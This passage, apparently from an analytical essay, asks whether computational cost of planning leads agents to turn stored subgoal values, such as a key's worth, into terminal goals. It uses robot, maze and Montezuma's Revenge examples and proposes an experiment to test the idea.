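Because planning takes time, an agent has good reason to store the value of the key instead of recalculating it on every trip, but not to stop recalculating it altogether. If planning takes 20 seconds, as before, and the robot plans one trip in a hundred from scratch, this adds an average of only 0.2 seconds per trip, and the robot finds out within a hundred trips that the lock is gone. Saving computation therefore makes the stored value lag behind changes, but the lag can be short.

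A stored value becomes detached only if something also prevents its correction. The robot that never tried the direct route lacked the necessary experience, and the key-collecting agents had stopped learning before the mazes changed. In Montezuma's Revenge, more experience would only have reinforced the mistake, because the reward was wrong. None of these failures follows from planning cost, although a long horizon worsens the lack of experience by delaying feedback on how a project turned out.

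An agent can't replan even once in a hundred decisions if a full plan would take years of computation. It can still check each subgoal against its reason, as STRIPS can, but only if it has stored the links between subgoals. An agent that stored only the subgoals' values can't correct them until it sees the outcome of the project.

Planning cost comes closest to producing a terminal goal when the horizon is too long for replanning, the agent has stored the values of subgoals without the reasons for them, and outcomes are rare. The studies of keys and investment funds did not create these conditions. A direct experiment would limit an agent's computation, let it learn the value of its own subgoals over a long project, and then change the final goal while it continued to learn. Terminalization would have occurred if the agent still pursued the old subgoals after plenty of contrary experience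 and had no other use for them.
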